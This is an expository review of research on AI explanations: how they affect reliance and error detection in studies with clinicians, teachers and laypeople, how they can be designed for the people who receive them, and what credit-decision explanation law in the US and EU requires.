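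The same group had found no significant gain in an earlier study with a similar system. In that study, the doctors saw all the model's explanations, including low-confidence ones, and also had to rate their own confidence and trust. In the new study, they saw only the explanation with the highest confidence and only had to make a diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have confused the doctors in the earlier study.

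Reviews of the wider medical literature have found mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered only studies with at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. This count doesn't account for the size of the studies or their effects, but it is consistent with the small average effect in Haag's meta-analysis.

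Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly much better record in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They count 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions as positive, but some of these studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI at all. In one, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions, and 88.5% accurate with SmoothGrad maps as well. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but the maps added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

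Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. One of the few stronger studies took place in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received predictions with GradCAM heat maps. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the result counts against the predictions as well as the heat maps.

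Clinicians' opinions of explanations were much more favourable than the evidence about errors. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 studies that measured either directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, using designs made for that purpose; two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the model in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Jackson and colleagues also describe three studies in which explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI's advice was wrong.

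### Why people follow wrong advice

*Overreliance* means following an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), it is the most common error in experiments on people who make decisions with AI. But researchers measure it in different ways, and some measures count mistakes that people would have made without the AI.

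Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found two measures in common use. The older one counts every case in which a person ends up agreeing with a wrong prediction. It therefore includes people who had the same wrong answer before they saw the prediction. The newer approach asks people to answer first and then considers only cases in which either the person or the model, but not both, was right:

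$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a teacher's initial predictions are wrong for ten students the model gets right, and he corrects six of them. His initial predictions are also right for five students the model gets wrong, and he keeps four of those. His scores are 0.6 and 0.8. A helpful explanation should raise at least one score without lowering the other. An explanation that merely persuades him to follow the model would raise the first and lower the second.

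In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment, students saw the prediction before they answered, so we cannot tell from the low error recovery how many students the explanation misled and how many would have failed anyway.

People may follow wrong advice because they take an explanation as a sign of competence. That inference is sensible with colleagues, who have often thought about a judgement if they can give reasons for it, but it works badly with a program that produces equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when it gave explanations, and other research in which deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones. Their own result for neutral explanations fits this account, and so does the puzzle solvers' increased confidence, but neither experiment directly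 tested what people inferred about the model's competence.

Checking advice also takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they could gain. Raees and Papangelis give the example of an email to one's boss, which people have good reason to check, and the mood of a tweet, which they don't. The trade-off can be put as a simple condition. A person has reason to check when

$$q\,B > C$$

where *q* is the chance that checking will catch an error, *B* is the benefit of catching it, and *C* is the effort. An explanation can change both sides. If it makes errors easier to see, it lowers *C* and people should check more. But if it convinces them that the model is competent, they will think *q* is lower and check less.

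*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* distinguishes the effort of doing a task from the effort of checking an explanation. It reports that explanations can reduce overreliance even when the design doesn't force people to think. The distinction helps explain why so many experiments found no such reduction. If checking an explanation is as hard as doing the task, the explanation saves no effort, and if the task is easy, people can find the AI's errors without one.

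The dermatologists' eye movements show that explanations can add work. When the doctors saw only the model's diagnosis, their eyes came to rest on the screen an average of 14.2 times per image if they agreed with the model and 19.6 times if they disagreed. When they also saw explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the explanations may not have reduced the doctors' effort, but redirected it towards understanding the reasons.

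Experiments may exaggerate overreliance if participants have little reason to make an effort. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople, often online workers, and many were given tasks unrelated to their knowledge. A teacher who will have to speak to the student has more at stake, but he also has other students who need his time. Clinicians can defer to a model too, as their 86% agreement with wrong predictions shows.

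### Preferring, understanding and checking an explanation

Even people who make the effort to understand an explanation may misread it. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists misread SHAP's plots, which are meant for people with their training. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who saw six kinds of explanation. Their understanding varied widely across the six kinds, and they often overestimated it. In another study, of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made the diagnoses less accurate.

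Asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to choose one. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of setting out a language model's reasoning, on tasks of varying complexity. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or broke the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning was better for verifying the answer. With the preferred formats, people more often reported faults in reasoning that was correct. They also reported high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to check it.

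False alarms are the opposite of overreliance, so too much trust cannot be the only problem with the preferred formats. A tidy plan may make reasoning look easy to assess without helping people tell right steps from wrong ones. The experiment compared formats only with one another, so it does not show whether people would have judged the answers better without seeing any reasoning.

### Can the reader verify the answer?

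*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify that the prediction is correct. On this view, which would account for much of this evidence, making the model's reasoning clear is not enough. Fok and Weld argue that explanations in earlier experiments rarely allowed such a check, and that most tasks would not allow an easy one whatever the method of explanation.

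This fits the difference between the law-school questions and the visual puzzles. A reader can compare an argument with the passage it is about and notice a step that doesn't follow. A heat map of a puzzle shows which parts of the image affected the model's score, but a student still has to solve the puzzle to know whether the answer is right.

This theory also fits the finding that explanations did not help people predict who would pass a course. An explanation might be that a student studies five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class. Participants could confirm both facts in the table on their screen, but the facts do not settle whether she will pass. Nobody can verify a prediction about the future when it is made, so the theory implies that explanations are of little use in early-warning systems or loan decisions.

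The condition is too narrow as a strict rule. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer produces arbitrary highlights that don't let anyone verify an answer from the evidence, but it would still improve decisions because the kind of highlight reveals whether the model is right. A well-calibrated probability can also help, by showing which predictions deserve a second look. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses, though they did worse when the AI expressed high certainty. The condition is more plausible if it also covers such indirect signs that a prediction is right.

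When people can't verify a prediction, they have to decide how far to rely on the model in general. Fok distinguishes *outcome-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether following it was reasonable given what the person could know. A doctor may be sensible to follow a model that is right 95% of the time and more accurate than she is, even in a case where it is wrong. In that case she has relied on it too much by the outcome-graded standard, but not by the strategy-graded one. Experiments that count only how often people follow wrong predictions use the outcome-graded standard.

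Unlike most participants in these experiments, a teacher knows things about the student that the model did not use. If the explanation for a flag is that the student has few logins, he can discount that reason because he knows that the student works from printed notes. He has not verified the prediction, but the explanation has helped him bring in new evidence. Experiments in which people see only the facts that the model used cannot measure this benefit.

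Whether an explanation has to be faithful depends on how the person uses it. A student can judge a legal argument on its merits, but the teacher needs to know what the model used. The physics student's few logins alone are enough for the risk formula to flag her, so an explanation that names them as a sufficient reason would be true. But the teacher would be wrong to dismiss the flag because of her printed notes, since the model would have flagged her anyway for her low quiz score.

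## How should an explanation be designed for the person who receives it?

A designer should start from the question the person is asking, then test whether the explanation improves what the person does. Methods such as SHAP start from the model instead and can give a student, a teacher and an auditor the same list of numbers. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and complained that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the subject for decades.

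### How people explain things to one another

Miller found that everyday explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why something happened instead of something else, which philosophers call the *foil*, and they often don't state the foil. Miller imagines a program that labels a picture as a spider. If someone expected a beetle, the program only needs to explain that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning the eyes or wings.

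The physics student's question "Why me?" has several possible foils. If she wants to know why the model flagged her rather than not flagging her, the answer is her low quiz score and few logins, since she would have to change both to clear the flag. If she wants to know why her risk is higher than that of a classmate who also rarely logs in but has no other warning signs, the answer is her lack of forum posts, which accounts for the whole difference between her 0.8 and the classmate's 0.7. In SHAP, the classmate would be the baseline. A developer who sets the baseline is therefore guessing the user's foil, usually without telling her. The system could instead let her choose the foil, or show her which one it assumes. Miller suggests the normal case as a default. For example, if a program diagnoses a patient with glaucoma, it could show her how her results differ from those of typical people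 without it.

People also *select* one or two causes from many, favouring those that are unusual and that they think the listener doesn't know. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants read about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and explained the assault to a partner. They cited either something about George or the circumstances, depending on which the partner didn't already know. By the same logic, a system should tell the student and her teacher different things, because she knows her quiz mark and he may not.

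An explanation can leave out too much. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete, though these explanations took more effort. Correct explanations that left out causes were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

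Finally, Miller treats explanation as part of a conversation, in which listeners expect a speaker to say only what is true, relevant and necessary. A speaker who breaks these rules can mislead people even with true statements. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later experiment, when participants learned that the facts had been chosen at random. Participants in the first experiment had apparently assumed that any fact they were given mattered. A teacher who sees attributions for all 40 features may make the same assumption. A system should therefore leave out irrelevant information, keep track of what it has told the user and let her ask follow-up questions.

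This research studies how people explain things to each other, so it gives designers ideas to test, not proven rules. Miller writes that if the goal is to gain a person's trust, a less likely explanation may sometimes be better than the true one because it is more convincing. This suggestion conflicts with faithfulness, and following it would serve the vendor of an early-warning system better than the student.

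### Five requirements, three methods

Swamy and colleagues set five requirements for explanations of predictions that people use directly in decisions. An explanation should arrive within seconds, be accurate or at least come with a level of confidence, help people act, make sense to people outside computer science, and be consistent across similar cases. Swamy and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods as a class fall short, since they often take tens of minutes and mostly give no measure of confidence. But the evidence in earlier sections shows that different methods fail in different ways.

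| Requirement | LIME | SHAP | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Depends on how many altered copies the model has to process | Exact values take too long with many features, so software samples or uses shortcuts | Fast with a greedy search, slow if the change must be the smallest |
| Accurate, with stated certainty | Can report how well the line fits, but not whether the neighbourhood suits the question | Can report sampling error, but not whether the baseline suits the question | One run of the model confirms that the change works, but not that it is the smallest |
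| Actionable | Only for small changes, and only where the line fits | Poor, since a positive value does not mean that lowering the feature lowers the output | Good, if the search alters only what the person can change |
| Understandable | Users need to know what a coefficient means | Even data scientists misread its plots | A plain sentence |
| Consistent | Varies with the random seed and the kernel width | Varies with the baseline | Several equally small changes may exist |

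Counterfactuals are most useful to the student, who wants to know what to change. They would help the developer less, because knowing how to reverse one prediction may not reveal that the classifier relies on the word "Posting" across its predictions.

The requirements can also conflict. LIME and SHAP give more stable explanations with more samples, but take longer to run. Consistency can conflict with accuracy, because a model can reach the same score for two almost identical students in different ways, as the risk formula does. If a designer forced the two students' explanations to match, at least one would misdescribe the model.

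### Finding out what people need

The five requirements do not tell a designer what an explanation should be about, but the designer can find out by giving users a list of possible questions and asking which ones they have. Q. Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller published such a list, the XAI Question Bank, in 2020. Designers can then match questions to methods. For example, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) pairs counterfactual explanations with the questions "Why not?" and "How to be that?" Some questions need no explanation method. If teachers mostly want to know how often the flags are right, the designer should show them that figure first. In the invented system of Kieser and colleagues, it was 37.5%.

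Interviews can reveal concerns that are missing from a list. Designers can also record people saying aloud what they notice as they do the task, then use the recordings to describe their *mental model*, which is their understanding of how the thing they are judging works.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to fake product reviews. The procedure has six steps: choose a classifier, map how users think about the task, generate explanations in the users' terms, set goals for the explanations, tailor them to the audience, and test them on people.

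For the second step, they interviewed ten online shoppers, who judged reviews while thinking aloud. The shoppers trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions, repeated urging to buy, and professional-looking photographs. The researchers put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0, which labelled each review real or fake and gave reasons based on the cues. A second prompt turned the reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for a shopper in a hurry. One explanation mentioned that the reviewer had bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son.

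Then 166 people compared these texts with a standard method that highlights the words that most influenced the decision. They rated six pairs on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better).

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

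Participants clearly preferred the text, but the table contains less information than it seems to. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and most other pairs of ratings were nearly as close. Participants seem to have formed one overall impression and repeated it across the ratings, with a partly separate view of the effort.

Nobody measured whether the explanations helped people spot fake reviews. ChatGPT labelled every review in the test correctly, so no participant saw an explanation for a wrong label, which is when a persuasive explanation does the most harm. The highlighting came from a different classifier, so the two formats explained different models.

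Naveed and colleagues see a dilemma behind these results. Highlighting may be faithful to the model, but it looked arbitrary to many participants. An explanation in shoppers' own terms makes sense to them, but it may have little to do with what the model did. Naveed and colleagues did not design their prompt to reproduce the classifier's logic. They propose that an explanation should account for both the model's decision and the evidence in the review, and that researchers should test the two separately, though their own study included neither test. One test would check the explanation against the model. The other would check whether users can work out why the evidence supports the decision, and object when it doesn't.

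A mental model can also be wrong. One shopper believed that fake reviews were long and polished until the system's labels showed her otherwise. An explanation based on that belief would have reinforced her mistake.

### Making people think first

A designer can change when people see an explanation instead of changing the explanation itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom study individual explanations and instead rely on a general impression of the AI's competence. They tested three *cognitive forcing* designs, which are meant to make people think when they decide. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

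The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

| Help | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation, with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

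When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers. But people without any AI still did much better on the same meals, so cognitive forcing removed only part of the harm from the AI's errors.

The cognitive forcing designs also produced no significant gain over all meals. An improvement of 19 points on a quarter of the meals would by itself have raised the total by almost 5 points, but the total rose by only 1. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. The designs therefore seem to have made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. That may be worthwhile if wrong advice is common or dangerous, but not if the AI is nearly always right.

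### What-if questions and conversation

A person who can change the input and run the model again does not have to guess what an attribution implies. The student could enter a better quiz score and see what happens to her risk. The result would be faithful to the model because it is the model's own output for that record. But her risk would stay at 0.8, and unless the tool suggested that she also try changing her logins, she might wrongly conclude that quizzes don't matter.

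Conversation lets people ask such questions in their own words. Miller describes EDGE, an early program that explained complex principles through dialogue. It tracked what the user knew, updated that record when she asked for clarification, and could handle interruptions. Its evaluation was anecdotal and involved few people. A language model can now hold such a conversation easily, but it may invent an answer. To prevent this, a designer could have the language model pass each what-if question to the risk model and report the result.

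### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explanation tools work like Bluster, and Miller thinks this makes people fixate on the recommendation. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. He recommends it for serious, infrequent decisions that leave time to think. A teacher's decision about how to help one student fits that description better than sorting 80 flags does.

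Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system with a measure called the *weight of evidence*. For a given option and feature, it is

$$W = \ln\frac{\text{how common the feature is when the option is true}}{\text{how common the feature is when the option is false}}$$

A positive value supports the option, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of students who fail a course had a low quiz score, compared with 15% of those who pass. The weight of a low quiz score as evidence for failing is ln(0.60/0.15), or 1.39. If few logins have a weight of 0.22 and regular tutorial attendance has a weight of −0.69, the total for a student with all three is 0.92 in favour of failing.

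The total can mislead a teacher because it leaves out how common failure is. A total of 0.92 multiplies the odds of failing by 2.5. If 50 students in 1,000 fail, as in Kieser and colleagues' example, and the three features are independent within each group, the student's probability of failing rises only from 5% to about 12%. The system should show the starting probability alongside the evidence.

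This problem did not arise in Le and colleagues' experiment, because they used equal numbers of cheap, medium and expensive houses. They asked 302 people to judge the price class of 12 houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for all three price classes, also without the prediction.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every option |
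|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between how likely people thought an answer was and whether it was right. Showing people evidence for every option gave the best score and took no longer than the other designs.

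Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the model. Compared with showing people the prediction, showing them evidence for every option reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 21 percentage points but increased disagreement with right ones by 7. If these rates stayed the same for a better model, people would get more answers right with the prediction once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if every error avoided by showing evidence became a right answer.

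Hiding the prediction also doesn't stop people from following the model. When the classes are equal in size, the model predicts the option with the most evidence, so people can work out its prediction from the evidence on the screen. For one expensive house, the evidence favoured a medium price, and every participant in that design whose reasons the researchers analysed chose medium.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how people decide as well as how often they are right. They used *signal detection theory*, which separates a person's ability to tell cases apart (*d′*) from the amount of evidence she wants before she says yes (*c*):

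$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of true cases to which she says yes, *F* is the share of other cases to which she wrongly says yes, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A teacher who identifies 80% of the students who will fail, and wrongly suspects 20% of the rest, has a *d′* of 1.7 and a *c* of 0. A teacher who identifies 60% and wrongly suspects 8% has almost the same *d′* but a *c* of about 0.6, which means that she tells the students apart about as well but wants more evidence before she suspects one.

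Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether themes, some of them decoys, were present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and *d′*, which measures how well people told real themes from decoys, did not differ significantly between the five designs. The designs did differ in *c*, which measures people's tendency to answer that a theme was present or absent.

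| Design | Change in *c* compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Recommendations reduced the evidence people needed to accept a theme, and reduced it most when they came with an explanation. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. Whether it is harmful depends on how serious false alarms are compared with misses. People without AI had a threshold (*c*) of about 1.16, which means they often missed themes that were there, so lowering it could be an improvement. A lower threshold would be worse for a forensic analyst, whose false alarms can implicate an innocent person.

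People who saw evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, and those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. Le and colleagues found no such delay, perhaps because their participants saw ready-made evidence for three options and did not have to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study in a clinic, warns that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

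The evidence can also be original documents instead of the model's numbers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants judged an AI's verdicts on claims and could open the relevant documents on the same screen. They judged the verdicts successfully whichever explanation they saw. About two-thirds opened every document, and people relied less on the AI when they used the documents. Those who chose to open documents may already have been more sceptical, so this comparison doesn't prove that reading them reduced reliance. But the documents gave people a way to check the answer, which most explanations in earlier experiments did not.

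### Different people, different results

A design that works for one group may fail with another. Doctors and patients, for example, often compare a diagnosis with different alternatives. A doctor compares one disease with others that could cause the same symptoms, while a patient may want to know why the system diagnosed her and not a healthy person. An explanation that distinguishes between two diseases would answer only the doctor's question.

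Experts and laypeople also respond differently to answering before they see the AI's advice. This order reduces overreliance among laypeople, but Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who answered first were less likely to use the advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In Benk and Miller's experiment, however, knowing more about the task made no difference to how much evidence participants wanted, although those who knew more were better at telling true themes from false ones.

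Buçinca and colleagues checked whether cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. Participants had to find the right ingredient to replace and choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the first group's success rate on the whole task from 2% to 11%. The second group's rise, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. If the second group benefited less, the difference therefore seems to lie in choosing the replacement, which is the harder part of the task.

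Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people trusted a design and wanted to use it, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, so relying on ratings would have led the researchers to choose the wrong design for catching errors. Swamy and colleagues report a similar problem with experts, who mostly preferred explanations that matched what they already believed. Ratings are still useful because a teacher who dislikes a tool may stop using it, but they don't measure whether the tool improves the teacher's decisions.

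The help people say they want can also differ from the help they like using. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence to an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster. Yet Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated AI help lowest in the designs that made them think hardest.

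## What must an explanation tell someone who has a legal right to reasons?

If a lender in the United States refuses an application, worsens a customer's terms or declines to raise her credit limit, it must send her an *adverse action notice*. The notice must either state the lender's "principal reasons" or tell her that she can ask for them. Congress created this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details.

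Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to be faithful, meaning that they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and must include any that was a principal reason. But it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

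Legislators had two purposes in requiring the notices. They expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions, a requirement that works only if lenders give their real reasons. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that applicants could improve their records or correct mistakes in them.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars published in 2022 and 2023 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew the circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In 2026 it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. Neither change affected the duty to give accurate reasons.

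### From a score to a list of reasons

The duty is easy to meet if the lender's model simply adds up points, because the lender can see where the applicant lost the most. It is harder to meet when features interact. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for such models at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it.

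The lender first groups related features into reasons an applicant would recognise, such as "late payments". It then picks a reference profile of an applicant the model would approve and calculates how much worse the rejected applicant's score is. Shapley values divide this gap among the groups, and the lender reports the groups with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues measure the gap in log-odds, where *p* is the predicted probability that the applicant will default:

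$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The test of the procedure used 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features each. The model rejected anyone whose probability of default was above 25%. The reference had a 1.6% probability of default, and the two rejected applicants had probabilities of 29.4% and 85.8%.

| Reason | Share of the first applicant's gap | Share of the second applicant's gap |
|---|---|---|
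| Length of credit history | 1.93 (59%) | 1.79 (30%) |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 (76%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 (36%) | 0 |
| Balances | 0.13 (4%) | −0.33 (−6%) |
| Use of available credit | 0.02 (1%) | −0.02 (0%) |

A credit inquiry is a lender's request for someone's credit history, usually made because she has applied for credit. A notice with two reasons would list credit history and inquiries for the first applicant, and late payments and credit history for the second.

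Without the grouping, the second applicant's two largest shares would be 1.85 for the number of accounts at least 30 days late and 1.71 for the amount past due, so she would in effect read the same reason twice and learn nothing about her credit history. But grouping can also hide detail she needs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of credit-card features does not show whether her balance was too high or her limit too low. If either figure is wrong, she may not know which to check.

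Nair and colleagues also want lenders to restrict the model itself. They argue that predicted risk should never fall when late payments rise, because otherwise a lender might have to give a reason that is faithful to the model but makes no sense. A neural network with such restrictions predicted defaults slightly better on new cases than one without them. They also object to models whose output jumps, including those built from decision trees, because two nearly identical applicants can get very different scores.

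### Which approved applicant?

Shanklin and colleagues asked which of the procedure's choices the law supports, and concluded that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, since the notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The official commentary gives two methods as examples, and one compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, which also helps her see what she lacked. The support is not conclusive, because the other example uses the average of all applicants and the commentary requires no particular method.

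The procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but Nair and colleagues' illustration uses one far above the standard for approval. The first applicant's log-odds were −0.88 and the threshold was −1.10, so she missed approval by 0.22. The table divides a gap of 3.24, more than 14 times as large. Most of that gap is the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one, which had no bearing on the refusal.

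Using a reference closer to her own record could change the main reason. Her three inquiries in the past year contributed about 1.01, or roughly 0.34 each, since the model's response to inquiries was mostly linear. One fewer would probably have been enough for approval. If the reference applicant had one fewer inquiry but otherwise the same record, inquiries would account for the whole gap and credit history for none of it.

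But someone with the same inquiries and a slightly longer credit history would probably also have passed, and using that person as the reference would reverse the result. Closeness to the threshold therefore does not settle which approved applicant to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages the shares over several approved applicants to avoid depending on one. The lender still has to decide whom to include and how much weight to give each. Shapley values add up exactly to the gap, but that does not show that these decisions were right.

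### Who gets the blame for a joint effect?

Shanklin and colleagues found that the law does not specify how to treat features that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
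|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the notice had room for only two reasons, the Wells Fargo procedure would name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had misreported how much of her credit she was using, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check that entry.

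Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it would leave out both factors whenever either alone is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the physics student's quiz score and logins. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement, but they say a lender using Shapley shares must justify letting a factor's share of the gap decide whether the applicant is told about it.

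A longer notice would help in this example, because four reasons would cover everything. But according to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be useful, and many credit models have more than four factors.

### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was nevertheless good.

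The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

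The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, as "actually scored" does in the United States. But a notice that gave only "length of residence" as a reason would probably fail the European test, because she could not tell from it how the company used that information.

A company cannot avoid the duty to give reasons just by calling its method a trade secret. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company may have to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking reasons. This gives the court or authority a chance to compare the explanation with the model.

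Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and university admissions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made by automated means alone. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

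The GDPR right is in force at the end of 2026, but the status of Article 86 is less certain. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system. If the rules were postponed, a lender could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to apply to yet.

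### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc methods cannot achieve the purpose of such laws. They distinguish *cooperative* contexts, where everyone involved wants the same thing, from *adversarial* ones, where interests conflict. Developers looking for a fault in their own model are in a cooperative context. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it are mostly in one too. All of them benefit from the most informative explanation.

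A bank and a rejected applicant are in an adversarial context. She may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest, and it usually has several defensible explanations to choose from. In the example with the joint effect, the bank could use Shapley shares and name late payments and inquiries. It could also rank factors by the effect of correcting each and name credit history and use of credit. Both notices would describe the model accurately but share no reasons. If the bank suspected that its data on credit use were wrong, it would be better off sending the first notice, which doesn't mention credit use, and the applicant could not tell why she received that one.

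Providers can also manipulate explanations outright, but the argument does not depend on that.

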